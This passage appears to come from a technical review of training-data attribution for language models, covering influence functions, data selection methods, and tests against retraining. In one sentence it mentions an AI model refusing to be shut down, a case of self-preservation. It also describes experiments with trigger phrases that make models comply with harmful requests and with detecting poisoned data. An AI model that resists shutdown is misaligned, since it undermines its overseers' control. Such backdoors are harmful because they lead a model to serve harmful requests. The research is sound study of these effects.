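The problem is easier to see in experiments with small image classifiers. Heo and colleagues selected from 5,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing and retrained the classifier on the selection. When the selection was small, selecting by ordinary influence drew nearly all the images from a few classes, and a classifier can't learn classes that are missing from its training data. Adding the interaction terms made the selection as varied as a random one.

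Averaging also works badly when scores for different targets differ in size. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, selected reasoning data for seven tests at once. The selection rule from LESS averages the scores within each test and ranks a training example by its highest average. Scores were much higher for MMLU than for BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, even though the training data was less relevant to MMLU. The rule therefore picked many examples for MMLU, but the resulting model did no better on MMLU than one trained on random data, so high scores for different tests are evidently not comparable.

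Dai and colleagues' remedy, BIDS, first rescales each column of the influence matrix to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then adds one example at a time, choosing the one that most exceeds the current selection's average score on any single target. In the example with A and B, without the rescaling, BIDS picks A first. The copy of A then matches the average on each target, while B exceeds it by 0.7 on target 2, so BIDS picks B next.

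When trained on 15% of the data, Llama-3-8B averaged 46.1 with BIDS, 45.7 with random selection and 45.2 with LESS. BIDS had a larger lead over random selection at 5% and 10% of the data, but never more than 1.2 points. Correcting the scale of the scores seems to remove a disadvantage without making the method much better than random selection.

### Measuring interactions by training

Heo and colleagues calculate interactions from gradients and curvature. Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, measured them. They define the value u(S) of a set of examples as the amount by which fine-tuning on it lowers the loss on held-out data, and the interaction between two examples as

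$$\varphi_{ij}=u(\{i,j\})-u(\{i\})-u(\{j\}).$$

For about 100 triplets of examples, predicting each triplet's value by adding up the individual values gave an average error of 0.014. Including the pair interactions cut the error to 0.004, so they account for most of the simple sum's error, at least in sets of three. In larger selections, tiny effects that involve three examples at once could add up, because a selection of 1,000 examples contains 166 million triplets.

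Interactions within a domain such as mathematics or code tended to be negative, as expected from redundancy. Many interactions between domains were positive, so training on both together helped more than the sum of the separate effects. Submodular functions can't represent positive interactions because they have diminishing returns. If two examples are worth 0.1 each but 0.3 together, the second adds 0.1 on its own and 0.2 after the first, so its return increases.

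Zhang and colleagues therefore first decide how many examples to take from each of eight domains, using a predictor fitted to the results of trial runs. They then take the highest-scoring examples within each domain. This method works with any score, so they could vary the score and the selection rule separately. The table shows the value of 1,000 examples selected from 50,000 for Qwen3-8B. The *oracle* score is an estimate of each example's value from a calibration step that takes a lot of compute. Randomly chosen examples had a value of 0.549.

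| Score | Top 1,000 overall | Equal number per domain | Learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.548 | 0.576 | 0.591 |
| EL2N | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| Oracle | 0.603 | 0.666 | 0.694 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether pointwise scores select worse data, because each column holds the selection rule fixed. Although EL2N uses no target, it did better than LESS under two of the three rules, and under all three with a pool of 200,000. Moving from the top 1,000 to the learned mixture mattered more than switching between LESS and EL2N.

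The oracle leads in every column, so better scores would still help a great deal. Zhang and colleagues write that EL2N recovers 97% of the oracle's value under their method, but it recovers 86% in the table and 94% in their results for the larger pool. The learned mixture has an advantage over the other rules because its predictor was trained on trial runs measured in the same way as the final test.

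In a further test, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on the examples selected for Qwen3-8B. Randomly chosen examples still lowered the held-out loss slightly, but the top examples by LESS, EL2N and even the oracle raised it. Rankings from one model can therefore select examples that make another model worse.

In *JI2S* (EMNLP 2025), Wei, Liu and colleagues also estimate the joint influence of groups of examples, as well as each example's separate contribution. They selected 1,000 examples from Alpaca, fine-tuned two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B on them, and report better results for all three models than with the full dataset or other selection methods. Beating the full dataset is a weak test of joint influence, though, because Alpaca contains many faulty examples and any method that avoids them should help. Heo and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it compares ordinary and interaction-aware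 influence with nothing else changed.

### LESS against random choice

Researchers use LESS as a baseline more often than any other influence-based method, so comparing it with random selection is a fair test of influence-based selection without any correction for interactions. *PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on four models with the same pool of about 270,000 examples. The table combines its results with those of the other experiments. Each difference is an average over the tests in that experiment, so small gaps between rows mean little.

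| Experiment | Model | Share selected | LESS minus random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 5% | +2.9 |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 5% | +2.5 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 5% | +2.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 0.5% | +1.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 0.5% | +1.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5% | +1.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | +0.6 |
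| Dai and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 5% | +0.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5% | +0.1 |
| Dai and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 15% | −0.5 |
| Heo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | −1.8 |

LESS improved Llama 2 models by 1.5 to 2.9 points but made little difference to most newer models. Lin and colleagues' experiment shows the same decline across four models, with the pool and the share selected from it held constant. Newer models may have already learned most of what these pools contain, which would make the choice of examples matter less. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that more capable models are less affected by poorly chosen data. The 4.8-point lead on MMLU in Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür's experiment is an exception, but it comes from a single run with a pool of MMLU questions, whereas the other experiments used mixed pools.

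Lin and colleagues think the fault lies partly in how methods like LESS average over the target set. Their method, PRISM, pairs each target answer with a wrong answer to the same question. It gives more weight to targets where the model already assigns a higher probability to the right answer because, they argue, training can strengthen this behaviour more easily. On Qwen3-8B, PRISM beat LESS by an average of 2.4 points, nearly all from TyDi QA. On Llama-2-7B, it did worse than LESS on MMLU and BBH, possibly because it gives less weight to what the model can't yet do. PRISM ranks training examples by a single weighted average and keeps the top 5%, so its gains come from a better-chosen target, not from keeping the whole matrix.

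Simple text comparisons are often as good as gradients. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2-7B, BM25, which only counts shared words, beat the gradient-based method LESS on MMLU and BBH and scored half a point lower on TyDi QA. RDS+, which compares embeddings, was the best method in Ivison and colleagues' tests, but no embedding method was best in every study. In Heo and colleagues' experiment, RDS+ scored 12 points above random selection on GSM8K but 18 points below it on SQuAD. An older version of RDS+ did slightly worse than random selection in Dai and colleagues' tests.

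A fair comparison would also count the computation used for selection, since a developer who picks examples at random can use it for more training instead. Zhang and colleagues put the total for LESS at 71 GPU-hours, including five fine-tuning runs on 1,000 examples. Five runs on all 50,000 examples took 29 GPU-hours and lowered the held-out loss by the same amount. However, Ivison and colleagues found that for selections of hundreds of thousands of examples or more, RDS+ beat random choice by about two points on average while using less computation in total.

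## Whether the scores predict what retraining does

An influence score predicts the result of a different training run, so the most direct test is to do that run. In a leave-one-out test, researchers retrain the model without each of a few dozen examples in turn, then correlate the measured changes in the query's loss with the predicted ones. To save time, they often continue training from the finished model instead of starting again. The test works best on small models, where the effect of one example is easier to distinguish from the noise between runs.

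The linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation introduced earlier, is based on removing many examples at once, which gives a stronger signal. For each random subset of the training data, researchers predict the change in the query's loss by adding up the scores of the removed examples. They usually average the LDS over many queries.

Suppose we fit the one-parameter model to the data 1, 2, 4 and 9, which gives θ = 4, and use 5 as the query. The formula predicts that removing 1, 2, 4 or 9 alone changes the query's loss by −0.75, −0.50, 0 or +1.25 respectively. There are six ways to remove two of the four examples.

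| Removed | Predicted loss | Loss after refitting | Predicted rank | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.75 | 1.125 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 9 | 1.00 | 2.000 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 9 | 1.25 | 3.125 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 and 9 | 1.75 | 6.125 | 6 | 6 |

The LDS is 0.77. The formula goes wrong when we remove 1 and 2, because the refitted parameter moves past the query to 6.5. Several of its other predictions are far from the true loss, but this doesn't lower the LDS, which depends only on the order of the predictions. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change the LDS either.

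Random variation between training runs limits how high the LDS can go. If this variation is as large as the variation due to the choice of subset, even perfect predictions of the average loss would correlate at only about 0.71 with the losses from single runs. Training four models on each subset and averaging their losses would raise the limit to about 0.89. A low LDS can therefore result from noisy retraining as well as from bad scores.

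A third test is to remove the top-ranked examples for a query, retrain, and check whether the loss on that query rises more than after removing random examples. This is closer to how people use the scores, but it doesn't test the rest of the ranking, so a method could pass it and still have a low LDS.

### Early tests on image classifiers

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran leave-one-out tests on networks of increasing size. For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, they compared the predicted and measured effects of removing each of the 40 most influential training images. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one with 44,000, and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network.

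The results also depended on the test image and on whether training used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. A small network trained on the Iris flower measurements had a correlation of 0.97 when trained with weight decay and 0.51 when trained without it. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was lower with weight decay (0.42) than without it (0.69). In one small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

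On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, but the retraining results were unreliable. Basu and colleagues measured the effect of removing an image by training for two more passes without it, yet two more passes with every image included lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. If that change varies from run to run, it can easily hide the effect of a single image. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence against influence functions, though the results on smaller datasets are harder to dismiss.

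The main reply is that most of the error Bae, Ng and colleagues found in their tests, described earlier, came from differences between retraining and the proximal Bregman response function.

### Tests on fine-tuned language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions did not work for Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B, both fine-tuned with LoRA. They tested two approximations of the influence formula, LiSSA and DataInf, and the plain dot product of gradients. They compared these with RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to its representation of the query.

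The first test mixed 20 harmful instructions with harmless ones in the fine-tuning data and used a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model as the query. In the second, each example belonged to a class, such as an emotion or a type of arithmetic problem. In the third, some examples contained trigger phrases that made the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example for Llama-2-7B was of the same kind as the query.

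| Test | Three gradient-based methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 80 examples | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, five classes | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammar tasks, ten classes | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
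| Five trigger phrases | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

All three gradient-based methods did worse than chance when 20 of 250 examples were harmful, since a random choice would have picked a harmful one 8% of the time. On Mistral-7B, RepSim's top choice in this test was harmful 96% of the time, but its top 20 choices contained only 16% of the harmful examples.

These tests assume that the most influential examples are those of the same kind as the query, but don't check this by leave-one-out retraining. For harmful data, the assumption is reasonable for the group as a whole, since fine-tuning on the mixture raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to 90.48%, while harmless data alone raised it only to 0.48%. But removing any one of the 20 harmful examples might have had little effect, because the other 19 teach much the same behaviour, so a low score for a single example could be correct.

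In one experiment, Li and colleagues retrained models on each method's top-ranked examples. RepSim's examples gave better models for emotions and grammar, while all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. RepSim was therefore a good way to select relevant data in these tests, but the experiment doesn't show how well either kind of score predicts the effect of removing an example.

The paper offers three explanations for the failure. One is that the Hessian of a large model has low rank, so the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by λ and contributes almost nothing. This fits the similar results with and without the Hessian, but low rank alone isn't enough to make the inverse contribute so little. The earlier model with parameters a and b also has a flat direction, yet curvature still determines its prediction.

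The second explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't clearly converge, which makes the gradients unstable. The third is that changes in parameters don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning both moved the parameters a distance of about 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. However, the influence formula multiplies the parameter shift by the query's gradient, so two shifts of the same length but different directions can have very different predicted effects.

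### When an example matters in one run and not the next

Panda and colleagues developed *f-INE* because the same example can appear critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Someone who deletes data based on a single run may therefore be responding to random variation in that run.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of a prediction into two parts. If f is the query's loss after training on a given dataset and f̂ is the predicted loss, then

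$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f),$$

where the average is over random starting parameters and data orders. A better attribution method can reduce the first term. The second stays the same whatever the method, because no one can predict from the data alone how the next random run will differ from the average.

One response is to predict an example's effect on the whole distribution of trained models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues) defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of a measured quantity with and without that example. This difference can be measured by the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move to become the other. If the loss on a query is always 1.0 when an example is present,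 but is 0.5 in half the runs and 1.5 in the other half when it is absent, then including the example leaves the mean loss unchanged but removes the variation between runs.

One way to estimate, without retraining, the distribution of models after removing training examples is to train several models on the full data and shift each one by its own predicted response to the removal. For small networks that predict the strength of concrete, shifting the models brought them closer to models retrained without a group of examples.

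Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions can arise without a convex loss. If training continues long enough, with a suitably shrinking learning rate, and settles at a minimum, the derivative of the training process approaches the influence formula plus a component in flat directions. The formula then gives approximate samples from the distribution of retrained models. This justification is better than the one that requires a unique minimum, but it still concerns the long-run limit, and language-model training often stops well short of that limit.

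*f-INE* measures an example's influence by how easily a hypothesis test could tell models trained with the example from models trained without it. This depends on how large the example's effect is compared with the variation between training runs. Suppose removing an example raises the average loss by 0.01. If the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best test on a single run would be right only 54% of the time, assuming normal distributions and equal odds. With a standard deviation of 0.005, it would be right 84% of the time.

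Panda and colleagues estimate this quantity from a single training run. In a test on instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B, they report that the estimate reliably detected poisoned examples that steer the model's opinions. This supports using it to clean data, but finding planted examples is easier than predicting the effects of ordinary ones.

### Following the training run

The influence formula uses only the final parameters, so it gives two identical training examples the same score even if the model saw one at the start and the other at the end. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, argue that this is wrong for language models, which often see each text only once. They estimate the effect of removing an example from the particular step at which the model trained on it. For plain gradient steps, the approximate rise in the query's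 loss is

$$\eta_s\, g_{q,T}^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]g_{z,s},$$

where s is the step that used z, T marks the end of training, and H_k is the Hessian for the batch at step k. Each factor in the product carries the change forward by one step. This is called *unrolling* the training run.

In the one-parameter model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, every later step multiplies the change by 0.9. After 50 steps, less than 1% remains. In a flat direction the factor is 1, so the change persists.

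Wang and colleagues combine everything in this expression except the query gradient into one vector for each training example, so a new query takes only a gradient and a set of dot products. When they applied this to Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text corpus, the estimated influence was briefly high at the start, low for a long stretch, and gradually higher again towards the end. Selecting data only in the first 4% of training gave about half the improvement of selecting it throughout.

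SOURCE approximates unrolling without keeping every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, divide the run into a few segments and treat the average gradient, curvature and learning rate as constant within each. For a segment with K steps and learning rate η, a gradient component along a direction with curvature c is multiplied by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K c}}{c}.$$

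With η = 0.1 and K = 50, the factor is 0.99 for a curvature of 1 and 4.99 for a curvature of 0.001. The undamped influence formula would give 1 and 1,000, because it assumes that training has finished moving along the nearly flat direction, but that movement has barely begun. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.2 gives 0.83 and 4.98, close to SOURCE's values. Influence functions are therefore roughly the one-segment case of SOURCE, and the length of training suggests a value for λ.

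In tests on regression, image classification and text classification, Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE predicted the effects of removing groups of training examples better than earlier methods. Its advantage was clearest when training was unfinished or had several stages. SOURCE needs gradients and curvature at several checkpoints, so with six checkpoints it takes roughly six times as much compute as EK-FAC does with one. If the gradients are saved, a new query doesn't require another training run.

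### MAGIC and the exact derivative

MAGIC calculates the derivative of the whole training run with respect to every example's weight. It uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) that works backwards through the training steps and recreates earlier states as needed. For a run of T steps, the algorithm takes about T + T log T steps of computation, but the number of states in memory grows only with log T.

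Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so they predict how one particular model would have turned out. They remove an example by setting its weight to zero, which leaves the other examples in the batch where they are. This avoids one problem Mlodozeniec and colleagues identify with fixing the random seed, which is that removing an example can shift all later ones into different batches.

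When random sets of 1% of the training data were removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA. EK-FAC and TRAK, which uses randomly projected gradients, reached at most 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, whereas the other two methods' scores had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's LDS was lower when 20% of the data was removed, as one would expect from a straight-line approximation.

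These results show that a first-order estimate can work very well for a neural network if the derivative is exact and the change is small. But the comparison exaggerates MAGIC's advantage for anyone interested in average behaviour across random seeds, because part of what MAGIC predicts is specific to one seed, and EK-FAC isn't designed to capture that. MAGIC's predictions can be averaged over several seeds, but each seed needs its own calculation.

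Each MAGIC query takes as much compute as three to five training runs. In the earlier example with 100,000 training examples and a 7-billion-parameter model, one training run takes about 3.9 GPU-hours, so MAGIC would take 12 to 20 GPU-hours for one target and 12,000 to 20,000 for a matrix with 1,000 targets. Computing only the row averages would take no longer than computing the scores for one target. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses how to recover the derivatives for many queries together.

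MAGIC also requires the result of training to change smoothly as the data weights change, which many standard training methods don't guarantee. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

### Where the remaining error comes from

Like TracIn, most unrolling methods assume plain gradient steps rather than those of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived an unrolling method that tracks AdamW's running averages as well as the parameters. They compared this method and the plain-gradient one with the result of removing one example from one training step and repeating the rest of the run. The table shows the rank correlations.

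| Model and training data | Learning rate | Assuming plain steps | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

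Using the right optimiser improved every result. In an experiment on a small network, most of the remaining error came from estimating the parameter shift with a straight line. A high learning rate makes that error larger at each step, and a long run lets it accumulate. Floating-point rounding and other hardware effects contributed much less.

The scores are therefore most accurate when training changes the model slowly and the example appears near the end of training. This is a problem for pretraining, where people often want to trace something the model learned hundreds of thousands of steps earlier. The limitation matters less for choosing the next batch of data. Deng and colleagues found that selecting data by its predicted effect only a few steps ahead often worked at least as well as using its predicted effect at the end of training.

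The correlations in the table can't be compared directly with MAGIC's LDS. Deng and colleagues predicted the effect of single examples, while Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the combined effect of removing 1% of the data from a run they had made smooth.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Even when the scores are accurate for small changes in a training example's weight, they may not show a developer how to change a model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on *abstention*, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score fine-tuning examples by their influence on the probability of abstaining on 300 target questions. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected the highest-scoring 2.5% of examples and the lowest-scoring 2.5%.

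One high-scoring example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. A low-scoring example paired a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?" with a confident comparison.

Luo and colleagues then retrained each model after one of three changes to the selected examples:

- deleting them;
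- doubling their weight;
- keeping the questions but replacing the answers, either with ones that abstain or with ones that don't.

The retraining runs all used the same data order, and comparison runs made the same changes to random examples. The outcome was how often the model abstained on a separate set of unanswerable questions.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved abstention in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the examples worked much better. The models abstained more when the rewritten answers abstained and less when they didn't, and both effects were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples. The strength and timing of the effects varied between models, and for Gemma3-4B, rewriting the low-scoring examples didn't produce the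 largest final change.

Luo and colleagues argue that negative results such as Li and colleagues' fail to separate two questions, whether influence functions find the right examples and whether changing the weight of those examples is an effective way to change the model. The rewriting results support this distinction. But influence functions are defined by what happens when an example's weight changes, and that prediction failed. A rewritten answer has a different gradient, as they acknowledge, so its effect can't confirm the original score. The ranking may have worked simply by finding questions similar to the targets, where a new answer would teach the model most.

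The failure of reweighting isn't a clean test of the formula either, because EK-FAC estimated the effect on the average log-probability of chosen abstaining answers, while the experiment measured how often the model abstained. Reweighting could have changed the probabilities as predicted without changing enough answers to show a clear effect.

### Agreement between methods

Retraining takes so much compute that researchers also compare methods with one another. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared EK-FAC with BM25. The study ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts, using the absolute value of the influence score.

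For OLMo2-1B, the top 100 documents chosen by influence functions and by BM25 overlapped by 11% on average. That is well above the 0.1% expected by chance, but most of the documents still differ. When Anders and colleagues dropped the Hessian and used gradients alone, the overlap with BM25 fell to 1%. Including the Hessian therefore brings the ranking closer to plain text similarity, perhaps because it suppresses patterns common to all the documents.

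Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were in EK-FAC's top 1,000, while 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000. Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to find candidates and EK-FAC to rank them. This would save a lot of compute, since EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 GPUs for each prompt. But if the candidates were BM25's top 1,000, it would miss 72% of EK-FAC's top 100.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods drew on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information and poorly between methods that used different kinds. Agreement depended heavily on the task but was stable across models.

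Earlier studies often found that very different methods did about equally well on practical tasks. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such methods may agree on which of two documents matters more without ranking the whole training set the same way. That agreement may be enough for selecting data. But when two methods give very different rankings for the same query, at most one can accurately predict the effects of retraining, and only retraining can show which one, if either, does.

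## What attribution shows about a model's behaviour

Researchers have used influence scores to study how language models generalise, reason, recall facts and pick up unwanted behaviour. Many of their conclusions come from reading the highest-ranked texts for a query and noticing what they have in common. A few researchers have also retrained models without certain texts, which is a much stronger test.

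### Wording, themes and word order

Grosse and colleagues found that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. The texts that influenced small models mostly shared words with the query, while those that influenced larger models more often shared its theme. The story about Hal, for example, shares a theme with the assistant's refusal to be shut down. This trend is in the influence scores, which they checked against the PBRF but not against retraining. They also used a coarser curvature approximation for their largest models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable across sizes.

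"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" reports that influence falls to almost nothing when the key phrases of a training text appear in the opposite order from the query. Suppose the query is "The institute's first director was" and the completion is an invented name, Maria Lenz. A training sentence with the same order would have a high score, but "Maria Lenz was the institute's first director" would have a score near zero. A likely reason is that a language model predicts each word from the words before it. The second sentence trains the model to predict the job from the name, but the query requires it to predict the name from the job.

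BM25 ignores word order, so it would score the two sentences about equally, and the drop can't come from shared words alone. The drop suggests that the scores reflect something about how the model learns. It also limits the claim about abstraction, because a model that had learned the fact itself, and not just one way of stating it, should benefit from either sentence.

### Procedures and facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) asked whether models answer reasoning questions by retrieving answers from their pretraining data. They scored 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The queries were factual questions and three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

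Each factual question had its own, mostly separate set of influential documents. For the mathematical problems, a document that influenced one question often had a similar influence on others of the same kind. Many of the top documents showed how to get a solution, for instance with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn general procedures from such documents and apply them to new numbers.

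The shared influence is good evidence that questions of one kind draw on the same data. It is weaker evidence that the pretraining text didn't contain the answers, because the scores cover only a sample of that text. If a model trained on a trillion tokens, a random sample of 2.5 billion would cover 0.25% of them, and a fact stated in ten documents would have only about a 2.5% chance of appearing in it. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents that supported the fact appeared among the top 500 for only 30–55% of the factual questions. Some of the missing documents may have ranked too low, and others may not have been in the sample.

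### Texts that state a fact and texts that make it more likely

A text *entails* a fact if the fact follows from what the text states. Chang and colleagues found that the texts with the most influence on a model's factual answer often don't entail the fact. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and Gecko on 5,415 facts. The table shows how often each method's top ten passages included one that entailed the fact, and how much one training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the answer.

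| Method | Wikipedia sentences: entailing text in top ten | Wikipedia sentences: rise in probability | C4: entailing text in top ten | C4: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31% | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding texts that entailed the fact, but the texts TrackStar found changed the model more. Training on Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, less than training on the texts TrackStar found.

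A model can learn to give an answer without learning the fact. Training on text that mentions New York makes "New York" a more likely answer to any question about a city. In C4, 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. When a fact was rare, the model seemed to guess from other clues. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess.

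Another reason is that training on a fact changes a model little when the model already predicts it with high probability. With cross-entropy loss, a training text pushes up the score of its next token with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. If a sentence states that Munich is in Germany and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 95%, the push is 0.05. In a sentence where the model gives "Germany" only 20%, the push is 0.80, sixteen times as strong. Scaling each gradient to the same length doesn't correct this, because the other words in the first sentence account for most of its gradient.

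Some results are noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. Long passages can also score highly by repeating a weak clue. One web page repeated a notice that an entry was "only available in" certain languages, including English, and ranked third for the wrong answer that *Présent* is in English.

TrackStar's lead in changing the model comes partly from how the test works. The test takes a single training step along a passage's gradient, and TrackStar looks for passages whose gradients match the query's. The test also measures how the finished model responds to one more training step on a passage, so it doesn't show which passages the model originally learned the fact from.

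TrackStar ranked entailing texts higher as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained for longer, which narrowed the gap between influence and entailment. This is compatible with the finding that larger models rely less on shared wording, since a text can state a fact in different words from the query.

Attribution also helped in examining answers marked wrong. Of the largest model's 1,592 such answers, 28.5% had at least one supporting passage in the top ten. Many of these answers were actually correct. For example, the dataset listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian and the model called him an actor, but he is both. For this use, the scores only had to lead someone to a passage they could read and check.

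### Removing a property from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues object that earlier work on pretraining never checked whether influential texts have the property that matters. A text may rank highly because it shares some other feature with the query that often occurs alongside that property. They designed an experiment in which they knew where the model had learned an ability:

1. They removed every sentence with a chosen property from the training corpus, as far as their filters could find them.
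2. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained, and looked for test items that only the first model got right.
3. They scored training sentences for the first model on those items and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

The main properties were four points of English grammar:

- reflexive pronouns that match their subject, as in "The boy hurt himself";
- words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore";
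- the words that can follow "there are", which include "few" but not "all";
- question words that have to stay next to their noun, as in "Which girls ran?" and not "Which ran girls?"

Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives the results for the largest corpus. Its last three columns show what share of the top ten training sentences had the property. Training sentences were ranked by the difference between their influence on the correct test sentence and on the incorrect one.

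| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Words after "there are" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Question words | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC's success rate ranged from 30% to 86%. BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly, since searching for "himself" is enough. It matched K-FAC on question words and did worse on the other two properties.

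The individual percentages are less certain than the order of the methods. Filtering hardly affected the words after "there are", so that row uses only 69 of the 1,000 test items. The full model had barely learned the rule for question words, and the filter for that rule missed 38% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample. When Sindlinger and colleagues judged the models by probability per token instead of total probability, K-FAC's result rose to 46.2% for reflexive pronouns and fell to 27.5% for words that need negation. The negation figure is based on only eight items. K-FAC ranked first throughout. Each comparison used a single training run per model.

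The ranking also depended on having an incorrect sentence to compare with the correct one. For reflexive pronouns and words that need negation, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone found far fewer relevant sentences. Someone who wants to explain a chatbot's answer usually has only the answer, and would have to write a suitable alternative to make the same comparison.

Facts were harder to trace to particular sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appeared together in at least ten sentences. For each fact the model knew, they removed the sentences containing both names, as well as sentences containing either name if that name was uncommon. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained on the filtered text lost 261 facts but gained 158 that the original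 model had got wrong.

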